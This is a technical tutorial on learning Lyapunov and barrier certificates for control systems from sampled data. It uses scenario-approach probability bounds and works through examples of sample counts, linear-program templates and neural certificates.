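# Learning barrier and Lyapunov certificates from data with scenario guarantees

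## What certificates prove and what samples can say about them

In control theory and formal verification, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves a property of every path the system can follow, without anyone having to compute those paths. The two best-known kinds are the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, and the barrier certificate, which proves that it never enters a set of unsafe states. Either proof is valid only if a few inequalities, called the certificate conditions, hold at every state they cover. For a system with simple, known equations, algebra can often show that they do. Many systems of practical interest can't be checked this way, because nobody has an accurate model of the machine or because the control loop contains a neural network. Researchers then fit the function to sampled behaviour and use the scenario approach,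 a theory of optimisation under randomly sampled constraints, to bound how often the conditions fail outside the samples.

### Two certificates and why they work

A discrete-time system has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures, which changes once per time step. A controller is a rule that computes an input u from the state. Once the controller is in place, a single map governs the system:

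x(k+1) = f(x(k)),

where f contains the physics and the controller together. A trajectory is the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … that follows from one starting state, and a transition is a state together with its successor f(x). Let X be the region of states under study, X₀ the initial set, where the system may start, and U the unsafe set. Without noise, the starting state fixes the whole trajectory.

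Suppose the origin is an equilibrium, so that f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V for it satisfies two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state other than the origin.

To see why this makes the state converge to the origin, suppose V and f are continuous and the trajectory starts in a closed, bounded set {V ≤ c} inside X. V decreases at each step, so the trajectory stays in that set, and V approaches a limit because it cannot go below zero. If that limit were some ℓ > 0, every state on the trajectory would satisfy ℓ ≤ V ≤ c. Over all states in that range, the one-step decrease V(x) − V(f(x)) has a minimum m > 0, so V would be negative after more than c/m steps, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the state tends to the origin.

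A barrier certificate B satisfies three:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state in X.

B starts at or below zero and no step raises it, so it stays at or below zero as long as the trajectory remains in X. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the trajectory cannot reach one during that time.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) gives the original conditions, which are for continuous time. The third condition there requires that the derivative of B along the flow not be positive. The paper also gives a weaker version that requires this only at states where B(x) = 0. As printed, with "≤", the weaker version does not prevent a trajectory from crossing from negative to positive values of B. For example, if ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, the derivative of B is zero at x = 0, the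 only state where B vanishes, so the condition holds. Yet the system travels from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where it is positive. Making the inequality strict where B(x) = 0 fixes this. In discrete time, a trajectory can also jump over the level B = 0, so the third condition has to cover more than the states on that level.

If safety is required for only T steps, B may increase along a trajectory. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) allows B to increase at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. Over T steps, B then rises by less than the full gap, so a trajectory that starts in the initial set cannot reach the unsafe set.

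All of these conditions are sufficient and, in general, not necessary. A failed search for a barrier certificate leaves the question of safety open.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Take a single state variable on X = [−1.6, 1.6], a machine that obeys x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.2x(k)³ + u(k), and the controller u = −0.5x. Together they give

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³.

A candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = x². From x = 1 the successor is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and V drops from 1 to 0.49, so this transition passes. From x = 1.6 the successor is 0.8 + 0.8192 = 1.6192, and V rises from 2.56 to about 2.62, so this one fails. For x ≠ 0, V decreases exactly when 0.5 + 0.2x² < 1, that is, when |x| is below √2.5 ≈ 1.581. The violating set, the states at which the conditions fail, consists of two short segments at the ends of the interval that make up about 1.2% of its length. The violation reflects actual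 instability, since a trajectory from 1.6 goes on to 1.619, then 1.659, and diverges.

To test safety instead, we let the system start in X₀ = [−1, 1], call the states with |x| ≥ 1.5 unsafe, and try B(x) = x² − 1. B meets the first two conditions, since it is at most 0 on the initial set and at least 1.25 on the unsafe set. The third condition fails on the same two slivers, but the system is still safe because the slivers lie inside the unsafe set and no trajectory from X₀ gets near them. A version of the third condition restricted to states with B(x) ≤ 0 holds and proves safety. The finite-horizon version from Rickard et al. also holds and proves safety for T = 10. It allows B to rise by anything less than 1.25/10 = 0.125 per step, and the largest rise anywhere on X is about 0.062. Whether B passes therefore depends on which set of sufficient conditions the engineer imposes.

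### The condition that needs the dynamics

The conditions on states alone involve the function and the sets X₀ and U, all of which the engineer has written down, so testing them at another thousand points takes very little computation. Rickard and colleagues therefore test these conditions on a dense set of generated points and count only trajectories as samples, because only trajectories require running the system.

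The successor condition is different because it contains f. When the dynamics are unknown, f(x) is available only at states from which someone has observed a transition. In the example, a record of the transition from 1.55 gives no direct evidence about the transition from 1.6. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) name two obstacles to solving for a certificate exactly, the continuum of states and the unknown model inside one of the constraints, and they consider the unknown model the worse of the two. A scenario program removes both obstacles by imposing the conditions only at sampled points, which leaves finitely many constraints, and by replacing f(x) with the observed successor in each. However, it does not directly constrain the certificate at states between the samples.

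With a neural network in the loop, the difficulty is instead proving that the conditions hold at every state, even though the formula for f is known and a computer can evaluate it at any point in a fraction of a second. A network with 100 rectified linear units, each of which either outputs zero or passes its input through, can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and f may follow a different expression under each. Such proofs were already hard before neural networks came in. Prajna and Jadbabaie remark that even proving that a given barrier certificate satisfies its conditions is hard, and they made the task tractable by restricting themselves to polynomials. For networks, the corresponding tools are SMT solvers, which use logic to search for a state that violates the conditions, and bound propagation, which computes bounds on the network's output over a whole region.

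More computation may close the gap for a known network, but for unknown dynamics no amount of computation on a finite data set will close it unless the engineer adds an assumption about how f behaves between the data points.

### Three statements that share the name "guarantee"

The literature contains at least three different conclusions about a learned function that satisfies its conditions at all N samples.

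The weakest guarantee concerns states. It gives an upper bound ε on the violation probability, which is the probability that the conditions fail at a fresh state drawn from the sampling distribution. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents this bound as the basic output of the scenario approach. If the samples in the example are drawn uniformly from [−1.6, 1.6], V(x) = x² has a violation probability of about 0.012, so the bound ε = 0.02 holds even though every trajectory that starts in the slivers diverges. The survey points out that such a bound cannot exclude rare but critical violations, and that ε would reach zero only with infinitely many samples.

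A bound can instead refer to trajectories. Rickard and his co-authors draw an initial state at random from X₀, run the system for T steps, and count the trajectory as a violation if the successor condition fails at any step. Their ε bounds the probability that a new trajectory is a violation. Since a trajectory that meets all the conditions is safe, ε also bounds the probability that a new trajectory enters the unsafe set. In the example, with initial states drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the trajectory-level violation probability of B is zero because no trajectory visits the slivers, while the state-level violation probability for the same function and successor condition is 0.012. The two probabilities are not interchangeable, so interpreting "ε = 0.01" in an abstract requires knowing what was drawn at random.

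The strongest statement is that the conditions hold at every state, as the proofs above require. Samples alone never establish this. One way to establish it is to assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the constraint can change with the state. A large enough margin at each sample then ensures that the constraint also holds at nearby states. If the samples form a grid that covers X, the conclusion for a noise-free system is certain, given the constant. With random samples, the guarantee no longer includes ε but still has a confidence level, because the samples may leave part of X uncovered.

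These statements can differ greatly in the data and computing time they require. Rickard and colleagues reran an earlier method of the every-state kind on a two-dimensional model of an electric motor. It needed 257,149 sampled transitions and about 750 seconds to show, with 99% confidence, that the motor is safe from every initial state. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories and took under a second to show, with the same confidence, that a new trajectory is unsafe with probability at most 1%. The sample counts overstate the saving somewhat, because one trajectory contains many transitions. More importantly, the second result is weaker, since it would still hold if one start in a hundred ended in the unsafe set.

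### Reading ε and β

Scenario bounds carry two probabilities, one nested in the other:

P( violation probability ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β.

The violation probability inside the brackets is taken over a fresh draw, with the certificate already fixed. The outer P is taken over the collection of the data, and 1 − β is the confidence.

Frequencies help distinguish ε from β. Suppose a thousand laboratories sample the same system. Each collects its own N samples, fits its own certificate, and reports the bound ε = 0.01 with β = 0.001. On average, at most one of the thousand reports is false, meaning that the certificate's true violation probability is above 1%. If a report is true, on average at most 100 of 10,000 freshly drawn states violate that certificate's conditions. Nobody knows which reports, if any, are false. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*,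 attribute such failures to a sample too unrepresentative to generalise from, the extreme case being the same constraint drawn N times.

In the small system, the true violation probability of V(x) = x² is 0.0118, slightly above 1%. Suppose an engineer fixes V in advance, draws 100 uniform samples, and announces "at most 1%" whenever all of them pass. In about 31% of repetitions, all 100 samples miss the slivers and the announcement is false. With 1,000 samples, this happens in about seven repetitions in a million. This calculation assumes that V was fixed before the samples were drawn. When the same samples are also used to choose the function, the calculation must account for that choice, which is what scenario theory is designed to do.

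Reducing ε requires far more additional samples than reducing β. In an example with three optimisation variables, Campi and colleagues need 5,206 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. By their formula, lowering β to 10⁻²⁰ does not quite double that number, while lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies it by ten. Authors therefore tend to set β so low that it hardly matters, and the strength of the guarantee then depends mainly on ε.

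The meaning of ε depends on the sampling distribution. Campi and his co-authors say this distribution can describe either how likely situations are or how much weight the designer gives them. With uniform sampling over a box, ε = 0.01 means one per cent of the box's volume, which may differ greatly from the share of time the machine spends in that part of the box. Both ε and β apply even to a system without noise, and neither measures randomness in the system itself. In a noisy system, the probability that a run stays safe is a separate quantity.

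### Where the method came from

Prajna and Jadbabaie took the barrier certificate from earlier work on testing whether a nonlinear model is consistent with data. To find one, they searched for a polynomial B for which certain polynomials built from B and the dynamics are sums of squares, a condition that a semidefinite program (a standard type of convex optimisation) can handle. The later *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extended the method to systems with random behaviour, for which the certificate bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set, but it still requires the system's equations.

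The scenario approach developed separately, in robust control, where a designer wants one controller to work for a continuum of parameter values. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, showed that sampling the constraints and solving the resulting finite problem gives a solution that is "approximately feasible" for the infinite one, and they gave an explicit number of samples for a chosen level of violation.

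Combining the two requires little more than using the successor condition at each observed transition as a sampled constraint. An earlier paper, *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019), used linear programming to compute what it calls PAC barrier certificates. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, in which "probably" corresponds to β and "approximately" to ε. Three papers developed the combination for unknown dynamics in 2021. Lavaei, Nejati and colleagues treated continuous time in *Formal safety verification of unknown continuous-time systems*. Salamati and his co-authors treated noisy discrete-time systems and tested their method on a room-temperature model. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* extended the method to the design of controllers. All three sought a statement about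 every state, with a confidence level, by relating the solution of the sampled problem to that of the full one. Rickard and his co-authors followed in 2025 with trajectory-level bounds, using a neural network as the certificate. By July 2026, Samari and colleagues referred to a few hundred articles on verifying systems and designing controllers from data with formal guarantees.

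## Choosing the data, the function class and the optimisation problem

The successor f(x) is the only thing the engineer cannot write down, so the samples have to supply it. How the engineer collects them determines which conclusions can be drawn later, and the choice of template determines whether an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the certificate.

### What counts as one sample

In one design, the engineer puts the system in a chosen state x, lets it run for a single time step and records the transition (x, f(x)). *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* uses data of this kind. The successor condition covers all of X, so the starting states have to come from all of X, including the unsafe set if it lies inside X. A simulator allows this, but with a real vehicle it may mean starting an experiment a metre from the wall at full speed.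 Samari and colleagues consider the approach suited mainly to simulators. Sampling from all of X lets the engineer bound the share of states in X where the conditions fail or, with a Lipschitz constant, make a claim about every state in X.

The alternative is to count a whole trajectory from a random initial state as one sample, as Rickard and colleagues do. This is easier to arrange, because the engineer only has to restart the system under normal starting conditions and observe it. It still carries some risk, since about 1.3% of trajectories in one of their test problems entered the unsafe set. The guarantee covers a new trajectory of the same length, from the same initial distribution, under the same controller. It doesn't extend to longer trajectories or to states that no trajectory visits. The same design works for noisy systems, because the randomness of a trajectory then includes the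 noise as well as the initial state.

Both designs need many restarts. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials*, use a single run instead. They assume that the dynamics combine functions from a known list, the dictionary, with unknown coefficients. If the recorded states vary enough (formally, if a matrix built from them has full row rank), the run determines the behaviour of the controlled system exactly. On a two-dimensional example for which an earlier scenario method had used about 60,000 samples, they need a run of three steps. They can use so little data because they assume the dictionary. If the true dynamics contain a term that is missing from it, the reconstruction is wrong, and no ε or β accounts for the error. The scenario method needed no dictionary on that example, but it did need a Lipschitz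 constant, which did not come from the data either.

### Where the samples come from

Since ε refers to the sampling distribution, violations in regions where that distribution has zero probability do not count towards it. For the earlier system f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³ with V(x) = x², sampling uniformly on [−1, 1] gives a violation probability of zero, although V increases near ±1.6. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* therefore requires every ball around every state of X to have positive probability, with a lower bound that depends only on the ball's radius. A uniform distribution on a box satisfies this, but the distribution of states in operating logs usually doesn't, because a well-controlled machine spends its time close to its set point.

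A second defect of logs is that consecutive states of one run are not independent. From x = 1 the small system goes to 0.7, 0.42 and 0.22, and after ten steps the state is below 0.002. A log of 1,000 transitions from such a run contains perhaps eight in which the state is noticeably away from the equilibrium.

Suppose an engineer nevertheless treats such a log as 1,000 independent samples and announces "V fails on at most 1% of X" whenever all the transitions pass. V actually fails on 1.18% of X, so the announcement is false whenever the engineer makes it. The run starts at a uniformly random point of [−1.6, 1.6], and if that point is outside the two slivers, every transition passes. The engineer therefore makes a false announcement in about 98.8% of repetitions, compared with the seven in a million calculated earlier for 1,000 independent samples.

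Wooding and Lavaei allow only one input-output pair per trajectory, so collecting a thousand transitions requires a thousand restarts. Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem because the dependence between transitions stays within a single sample. For this approach, Rickard and colleagues assume that no individual trajectory has positive probability, which rules out drawing initial states from a short fixed list.

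### Which functions to search

A template fixes a family of functions and leaves some coefficients free. The classical choice is a polynomial,

B(x) = b₁p₁(x) + b₂p₂(x) + … ,

where each p is a product of powers of the state variables and the b's are free. At a recorded transition, every p(x) and every p(f(x)) is a known number, so each certificate condition becomes a linear inequality in the b's. Nothing in this depends on the p's being polynomials. Sines or exponentials would do as well, provided the engineer fixes them in advance.

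A polynomial of degree q in n variables has (n + q)!/(n! q!) coefficients: 6 for a quadratic in two dimensions, 45 for a quadratic in eight, and 495 for a quartic in eight. More coefficients make it more likely that the family contains a valid certificate, but they also increase the number of samples that the standard scenario bound requires.

A neural network keeps the linearity if only its last layer is free. Its output is then a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, which serve as the p's. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) first train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer and find its weights by a linear program over sampled states. Their systems are noisy and run in continuous time, so the conditions contain second derivatives of the certificate. This rules out networks of rectified linear units,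 so they use smooth networks.

When Kong and colleagues skipped the second stage and imposed the conditions on the pre-trained network as it stood, at least one sample violated a condition in every case study. The second stage also needs fresh samples, because the bound assumes that its samples played no part in choosing the template, and samples used to train the hidden layers would have helped to choose it.

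If the hidden layers are trained as well, the coefficients are inside the activation functions and the problem is no longer linear, or even convex, so the classical scenario bound that Kong and colleagues use does not apply. Rickard and colleagues train every weight and derive their bound from a compression set instead.

### The robust program and its sampled version

Once the template is fixed, the search becomes an optimisation problem. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems*, and *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* first write it as a robust program, whose constraints must hold at every state. A version for a noise-free system and a horizon of T steps is to minimise K over the coefficients b, two numbers λ and c, and K itself, subject to:

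- B(x) ≤ K for every x in X₀;
- B(x) ≥ λ − K for every x in U;
- B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ c + K for every x in X;
- cT − λ ≤ K;
- c ≥ 0, and every coefficient b lies between −1 and 1.

Here λ is the level that B must reach on the unsafe set, and c is the rise allowed per step. The slack variable K loosens all the main constraints when it is positive and tightens them when it is negative.

If the smallest K is negative, the earlier finite-horizon argument proves safety, because B starts below zero and stays below cT, which is less than λ by the fourth constraint.

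The program always has a feasible solution, because B = 0 with λ = c = 0 gives K = 0. An optimal value of zero therefore means that the search found no certificate. The coefficients need limits because multiplying b, λ, c and K by ten turns K = −0.1 into K = −1 without materially changing the certificate, so K would otherwise have no minimum.

The scenario program keeps the objective and imposes these constraints only at the samples. For a quadratic barrier in two dimensions,

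B(x₁, x₂) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁² + b₄x₁x₂ + b₅x₂²,

write (p, q) for a sampled state and (p′, q′) for its recorded successor. The complete list of constraints is:

- for each sampled initial state, b₀ + b₁p + b₂q + b₃p² + b₄pq + b₅q² ≤ K;
- for each sampled unsafe state, b₀ + b₁p + b₂q + b₃p² + b₄pq + b₅q² ≥ λ − K;
- for each transition, b₁(p′ − p) + b₂(q′ − q) + b₃(p′² − p²) + b₄(p′q′ − pq) + b₅(q′² − q²) ≤ c + K;
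- once, cT − λ ≤ K;
- once, c ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ b₀, …, b₅ ≤ 1.

The constant b₀ drops out of the third line because it appears on both sides of the transition. For example, in a test system from Rickard and colleagues, x₁ becomes x₁ − 0.05x₂ and x₂ becomes x₂ + 0.05(x₁ − x₂). The state (1, 1) moves to (0.95, 1), which gives the row −0.05b₁ − 0.0975b₃ − 0.05b₄ ≤ c + K. An engineer could write the same row from measurements of the two states, without knowing the equations.

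The decision variables are the six coefficients plus λ, c and K, so d = 9. The program for noisy systems in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* has the same number of decision variables, which the paper writes as Q + 3. Q must be the number of coefficients, but the paper's algorithm listing describes it as the degree of the certificate. That would give d = 5 in this example, and understating d makes the bound look better than it is.

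When K is negative, −K is the margin by which the conditions hold at the worst sampled point. Kong and colleagues impose the conditions at the samples without a slack such as K, and use the objective to make the certificate as large as possible on the unsafe set, which improves their bound on the probability of a safe run. Without the slack, their program may have no solution, whereas a program with slack always returns a function and a measure of how far it falls short of the conditions.

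If all samples are drawn from X, few or none may land in the initial and unsafe sets, where the first two conditions in the list apply. In an eight-dimensional test problem of Rickard et al., X is the box [−2.2, 2.2]⁸ and the initial set is [0.9, 1.1]⁸, so a uniform draw from X lands in the initial set about once in 55 billion tries. A function could therefore violate the first condition on the whole initial set while barely changing the violation probability over X. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, in *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, avoid this by drawing N samples from each of the three sets separately. The overall confidence is then lower, 1 − 3β, because each of the three bounds can fail.

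### Adding a controller

So far the controller has been part of f. To design it together with the certificate, the engineer records triples of a state x, an input u and the successor f(x, u). The resulting function is a control barrier certificate.

The obvious approach is to give the controller a template too, say a polynomial π(x) with free coefficients, and to require B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ B(x) + c. This fails with recorded data. The successor under π(x) depends on coefficients that nobody knows yet, so the engineer cannot measure it in advance, and the coefficients sit inside f. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* replaces the condition. For a single input and no noise, the replacement is

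B(f(x, u)) + (u − π(x)) ≤ B(x) + c, for every state x and every allowed input u.

When u = π(x), the bracket vanishes and leaves the ordinary barrier condition, so the controller π is safe if the inequality holds. The inequality is linear in the coefficients of both B and π, and the data can use any inputs in the allowed range. Further linear constraints keep π(x) within that range. In the two-dimensional example, a quadratic π adds six variables and brings d to 15.

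The linearity means that the method can succeed only on systems that are already safe with the input held at its upper limit. The inequality must also hold when u is the largest allowed input. Since π(x) may not exceed that input, the bracket cannot be negative there, so B satisfies the ordinary barrier condition under the constant maximum input.

The small system, which obeys x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.2x(k)³ + u(k) before the controller is added, shows what this excludes. With the same initial and unsafe sets and u limited to [−0.8, 0.8], the earlier controller, u = −0.5x, respects the input limits and is safe. However, the constant input 0.8 takes the state from 0.65 to about 1.505, just past the unsafe limit of 1.5, so no B and π can satisfy the inequality, whatever their degree and however many samples the engineer collects.

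Other methods search for the controller and the certificate separately. For linear systems, Wooding and Lavaei first compute a controller from the recorded run, then search for a certificate of the resulting closed loop, so the second step has no products of unknowns. Kong and colleagues also keep the controller fixed in their scenario program. They train the controller and certificate jointly only in a different method, which requires the system's equations.

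### Letting the barrier rise for a few steps

The one-step condition is strict: a function that rises once and then falls well below its old value fails it. A k-inductive certificate, for a fixed whole number k, tolerates temporary rises. In the version that Wooding and Lavaei use, B is at most γ on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set, and for every state in X:

- B rises by at most a in one step;
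- after k steps, B is no higher than it was at the start.

The levels must also satisfy λ > γ + (k − 1)a. The proof cuts a trajectory into blocks of k steps. B is at most γ at the start of every block and can rise by at most a in each of the k − 1 steps before the next block starts, so it never reaches λ.

Consider a system in which x₁ becomes 2x₂ and x₂ becomes x₁/4, on the box |x₁| ≤ 4, |x₂| ≤ 1. It starts in the unit disc, and states with |x₁| ≥ 3 are unsafe. The function B = x₁² + x₂² fails the one-step condition, because the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0) and B rises from 1 to 4. Two steps, however, halve every state, which divides B by four. With k = 2, γ = 1, a = 3 and λ = 9, all the conditions hold, because 1 + 3 < 9. A full quadratic template wouldn't need the k-step relaxation, because it contains x₁² + 4x₂², which never rises and is also a valid barrier. The relaxation is useful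 when the template is too narrow to contain an ordinary barrier, and raising k is then an alternative to raising the template's degree.

In this version the program stays linear, since the values of B at the start, after one step and after k steps are all linear in the coefficients. Each sample now needs the state after k steps as well as the state after one.

Murali and colleagues use a different relaxation. They require B to stay at or below γ for the first k steps from the initial set. After that, if B has been at or below γ for k states in a row, it must also be so at the next state. A linear program cannot express this "if … then" condition directly, so they replace it with a single inequality that has extra non-negative multipliers, one for each of the k states. The unknown multipliers multiply the unknown coefficients of B, which makes the problem bilinear and not convex. They therefore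 guess the multipliers and solve a linear program for B, then fix B and solve another for the multipliers, and repeat until the objective value stops improving. This procedure may not reach the best solution. In some of their experiments, a larger k increased the margin with the same number of samples, so increasing k can make a search succeed that would otherwise have needed more data.

### Training a neural certificate

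A fully trained network has no linear program behind it. Training instead minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the current function breaks the conditions at the samples. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use one term for each condition. For k = 1 their loss is in essence the sum of three averages:

- over sampled initial states, max(0, B(x) + η);
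- over sampled unsafe states, max(0, η − B(x));
- over transitions, max(0, B(f(x)) − B(x) + η).

Each term is zero where its condition holds with at least η to spare, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The paper allows a different η for each condition. With η = 0, the function B = 0 would have zero loss but prove nothing, so at least one of the first two terms needs a positive η.

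A small average loss can include a large violation at one sample. With 1,000 transitions and η = 0.01, a loss of 0.001 is compatible with B rising by 0.99 at one transition. However, any sample that violates a condition even without the margin η adds at least 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001 to the loss, so with 1,000 points in each group, a total loss below that value shows that the conditions hold at every sample. Wooding and colleagues can therefore recommend training with stricter conditions than necessary, since the function may satisfy the required ones even if the loss never reaches zero.

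Rickard and colleagues penalise the worst trajectory instead of the average. Their loss adds a term for the conditions on states to the largest trajectory loss in the data. For safety, a trajectory's loss is the amount by which its largest one-step rise in B exceeds their finite-horizon allowance. The paper gives the formula only for a related property, reaching a goal set, where B must fall by a minimum amount at each step. That formula has a minus sign where the stated condition requires a plus, so as printed it penalises functions that fall steeply and gives zero loss to functions that rise fast enough.

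Zero loss at the samples shows only that the certificate conditions hold at those points. Kong and colleagues also construct a loss that is zero only if the conditions hold throughout X. They divide X into cells, compute guaranteed bounds on the certificate and its expected rate of change over each cell, and penalise the worst value that the bounds allow. This method uses no samples, but it requires the system's equations, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension.

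Rickard and his co-authors test the conditions on states alone at a dense set of generated points, which stands in for an integral over the sets involved. Passing this test does not prove that the conditions hold between the points. For example, let the initial set be [−1, 1] and the points be 0.1 apart, and let B(x) be x² − 1 plus a triangular spike of height 2 and total width 0.08 centred at x = 0.05. Three rectified linear units can produce this spike. B satisfies the initial-set condition at every grid point, but B(0.05) is about 1, so an initial state lies above the level that is supposed to separate it from the unsafe set.

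Under their theorem, a trajectory is a violation if the certificate breaks either the trajectory condition or the conditions on states. If the conditions on states fail anywhere, every trajectory is a violation, and the violation probability is 1 regardless of the ε computed from the trajectory data. Neither ε nor β covers this error, because the theory assumes that the conditions on states hold.

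The engineer can prove the conditions that do not involve f. If B is a convex quadratic and the initial set is a box, B reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, so checking the corners (four in two dimensions, 256 in eight) proves the condition on the initial set. If B is a neural network, the engineer needs an SMT solver or bound propagation, but applies it only to B and does not need to know the dynamics.

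## Computing the probability that the conditions fail

When a certificate satisfies its conditions at all N samples, the method for calculating ε depends on how much the samples influenced the choice of function. If they had no influence, a short binomial formula gives ε. If a convex program chose the function from the samples, the formula must also account for the number of decision variables. If gradient descent sets every weight of a neural network, counting variables no longer works, and the bound depends instead on how many of the samples the training algorithm needed.

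### Testing a certificate on fresh samples

Suppose the engineer fixes a certificate and only then draws N independent samples. If the violation probability exceeds ε, each sample satisfies the conditions with probability below 1 − ε, and all N do so with probability below (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who announces "at most ε" only when every sample passes therefore has confidence 1 − β if

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

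For ε = β = 0.01, N must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so 459 samples are enough. This holds whether each sample is a state, a transition or a whole trajectory, and however the certificate was obtained.

The test can tolerate failures. If r of the N samples fail, ε is the solution of

Σ C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β, summed over k = 0, …, r,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most r failures when the violation probability is exactly ε. With one failure, the engineer needs 662 samples instead of 459 to reach the same ε and β. With 13 failures among 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 0.036, nearly three times the observed frequency.

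An engineer who retrains the certificate after a disappointing test can't reuse the same test samples, because they influenced the choice of certificate. One remedy is to draw new samples. Another is to prepare several candidates before drawing any test samples and divide β among them. With ten candidates at β = 0.001 each, the test needs 688 samples for ε = 0.01, and the overall confidence is still 99%.

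### Solving a convex scenario program

A scenario program uses the samples to choose the certificate, so the test formula does not apply to its solution. Scenario theory supplies a replacement. Suppose the program has d decision variables, each sample imposes constraints that are convex in those variables, and the samples are independent. Suppose also that the program has a solution, and that a rule fixed in advance selects one if several are optimal. If

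N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with confidence 1 − β, the solution violates the constraints of a fresh sample with probability at most ε. This is the formula behind the figure of 5,206 samples that Campi and colleagues gave for three variables.

For ε = β = 0.01 and d = 10, the formula gives 200 × (4.605 + 10), or 2,922 samples after rounding up, about six times as many as the test of a fixed certificate needs. A sharper version of the theorem uses the binomial sum from the test, with r = d − 1, and needs only about 1,870 samples in this example. Under this version, searching over ten variables takes as many samples as testing a fixed certificate when nine samples fail.

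Neither version depends explicitly on the state dimension, the smoothness of f or the shape of the sampling distribution. The state dimension affects the number of samples only if the template grows with it. The quadratic barrier program in two dimensions has d = 9 and needs 2,722 samples by the simple formula. In eight dimensions, a quadratic template has d = 48 and needs 10,522 samples, and a quartic one has d = 498 and needs 100,522.

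The bound covers the constraints as the program solved them, including the slack K, so it is useful only when K is negative. If the optimal K is 0.02, for example, the theorem bounds the probability that B rises by more than c + 0.02 in one step, which does not in general prove anything about safety.

The engineer also has to choose N and the template before looking at the data. They can try a quadratic template first and a quartic one if that fails, provided each uses β/2. Halving β adds only 139 samples at ε = 0.01.

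### A linear program for the last layer

The last-layer program of Kong and colleagues brings neural networks under this theorem. Their certificate is

V(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … ,

where each φ is a frozen unit of the last hidden layer and the θ's are free. A constant feature supplies the bias. For their noisy continuous-time systems, the successor condition limits the expected rate of change of V. That rate is also linear in the θ's: it equals θ₁ψ₁(x) + θ₂ψ₂(x) + … , where each ψ is the expected rate of change of the corresponding φ, calculated from the system's equations.

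The program maximises a level ℓ under these constraints at every sampled state x:

- V(x) ≥ 0;
- V(x) ≤ 1 if x is in the initial set;
- V(x) ≥ ℓ if x is in the unsafe set;
- the expected rate of change of V at x is below zero by a small fixed amount, unless x lies inside the goal or unsafe set.

A linear programming solver can handle hundreds of thousands of such rows. With 16 units in the last hidden layer, the variables are 16 weights, the bias and ℓ, so d = 18. The paper's theorem leaves out ℓ, which makes d one too small, but the reported bounds appear to use the right count. For N = 100,000 and confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, Kong and colleagues report ε = 0.00056, the value that the sharper binomial version gives for d = 18. The simple formula would give 0.00077.

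A small initial set may receive no samples, so the sampling distribution puts probability 0.1 on each of the initial, goal and unsafe sets and 0.7 on the rest of X, and is uniform within each part. Because the initial set has probability 0.1, a bound of 0.00056 under this distribution means that the conditions fail on at most 0.56% of that set.

This second stage needs fresh samples because, if the frozen layers depend on the program's samples, the number of last-layer weights no longer measures how closely the function can fit the data.

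The earlier one-dimensional system, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³ on [−1.6, 1.6], shows how wrong the bound can be. The function −x² rises at 98.8% of states, so it fails the successor condition there. Suppose we record 3,000 transitions and train a wide hidden layer until one of its features equals −x² plus a tall, very thin spike at each recorded state. This feature falls along every recorded transition, because each one starts on top of a spike and ends between spikes. A last layer with one weight and a bias has d = 2, and for 3,000 samples and β = 0.01 the simple formula gives ε = 0.0044, but the true violation probability is close to 0.988. With 3,000 fresh transitions, nearly all the starting states would miss the spikes and the program would reject the feature.

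In the theorem of Kong and colleagues, the samples are drawn after the network is pre-trained, which implies this separation. The paper does not state it explicitly, even though it allows pre-training that penalises violations at sampled states.

### Training every weight and finding a compression set

If the hidden layers are trained too, the theorem no longer applies. Even if it did, it would give ε = 0.125 for a small network with 51 weights, using 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁵. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 preprint, bases its bound on a number of samples instead of the number of weights. These samples form a compression set, a subset of the trajectories from which the training algorithm returns the same certificate as from all of them. If 20 trajectories out of 1,000 determine the certificate, the other 980 did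 not affect it and serve much like test data.

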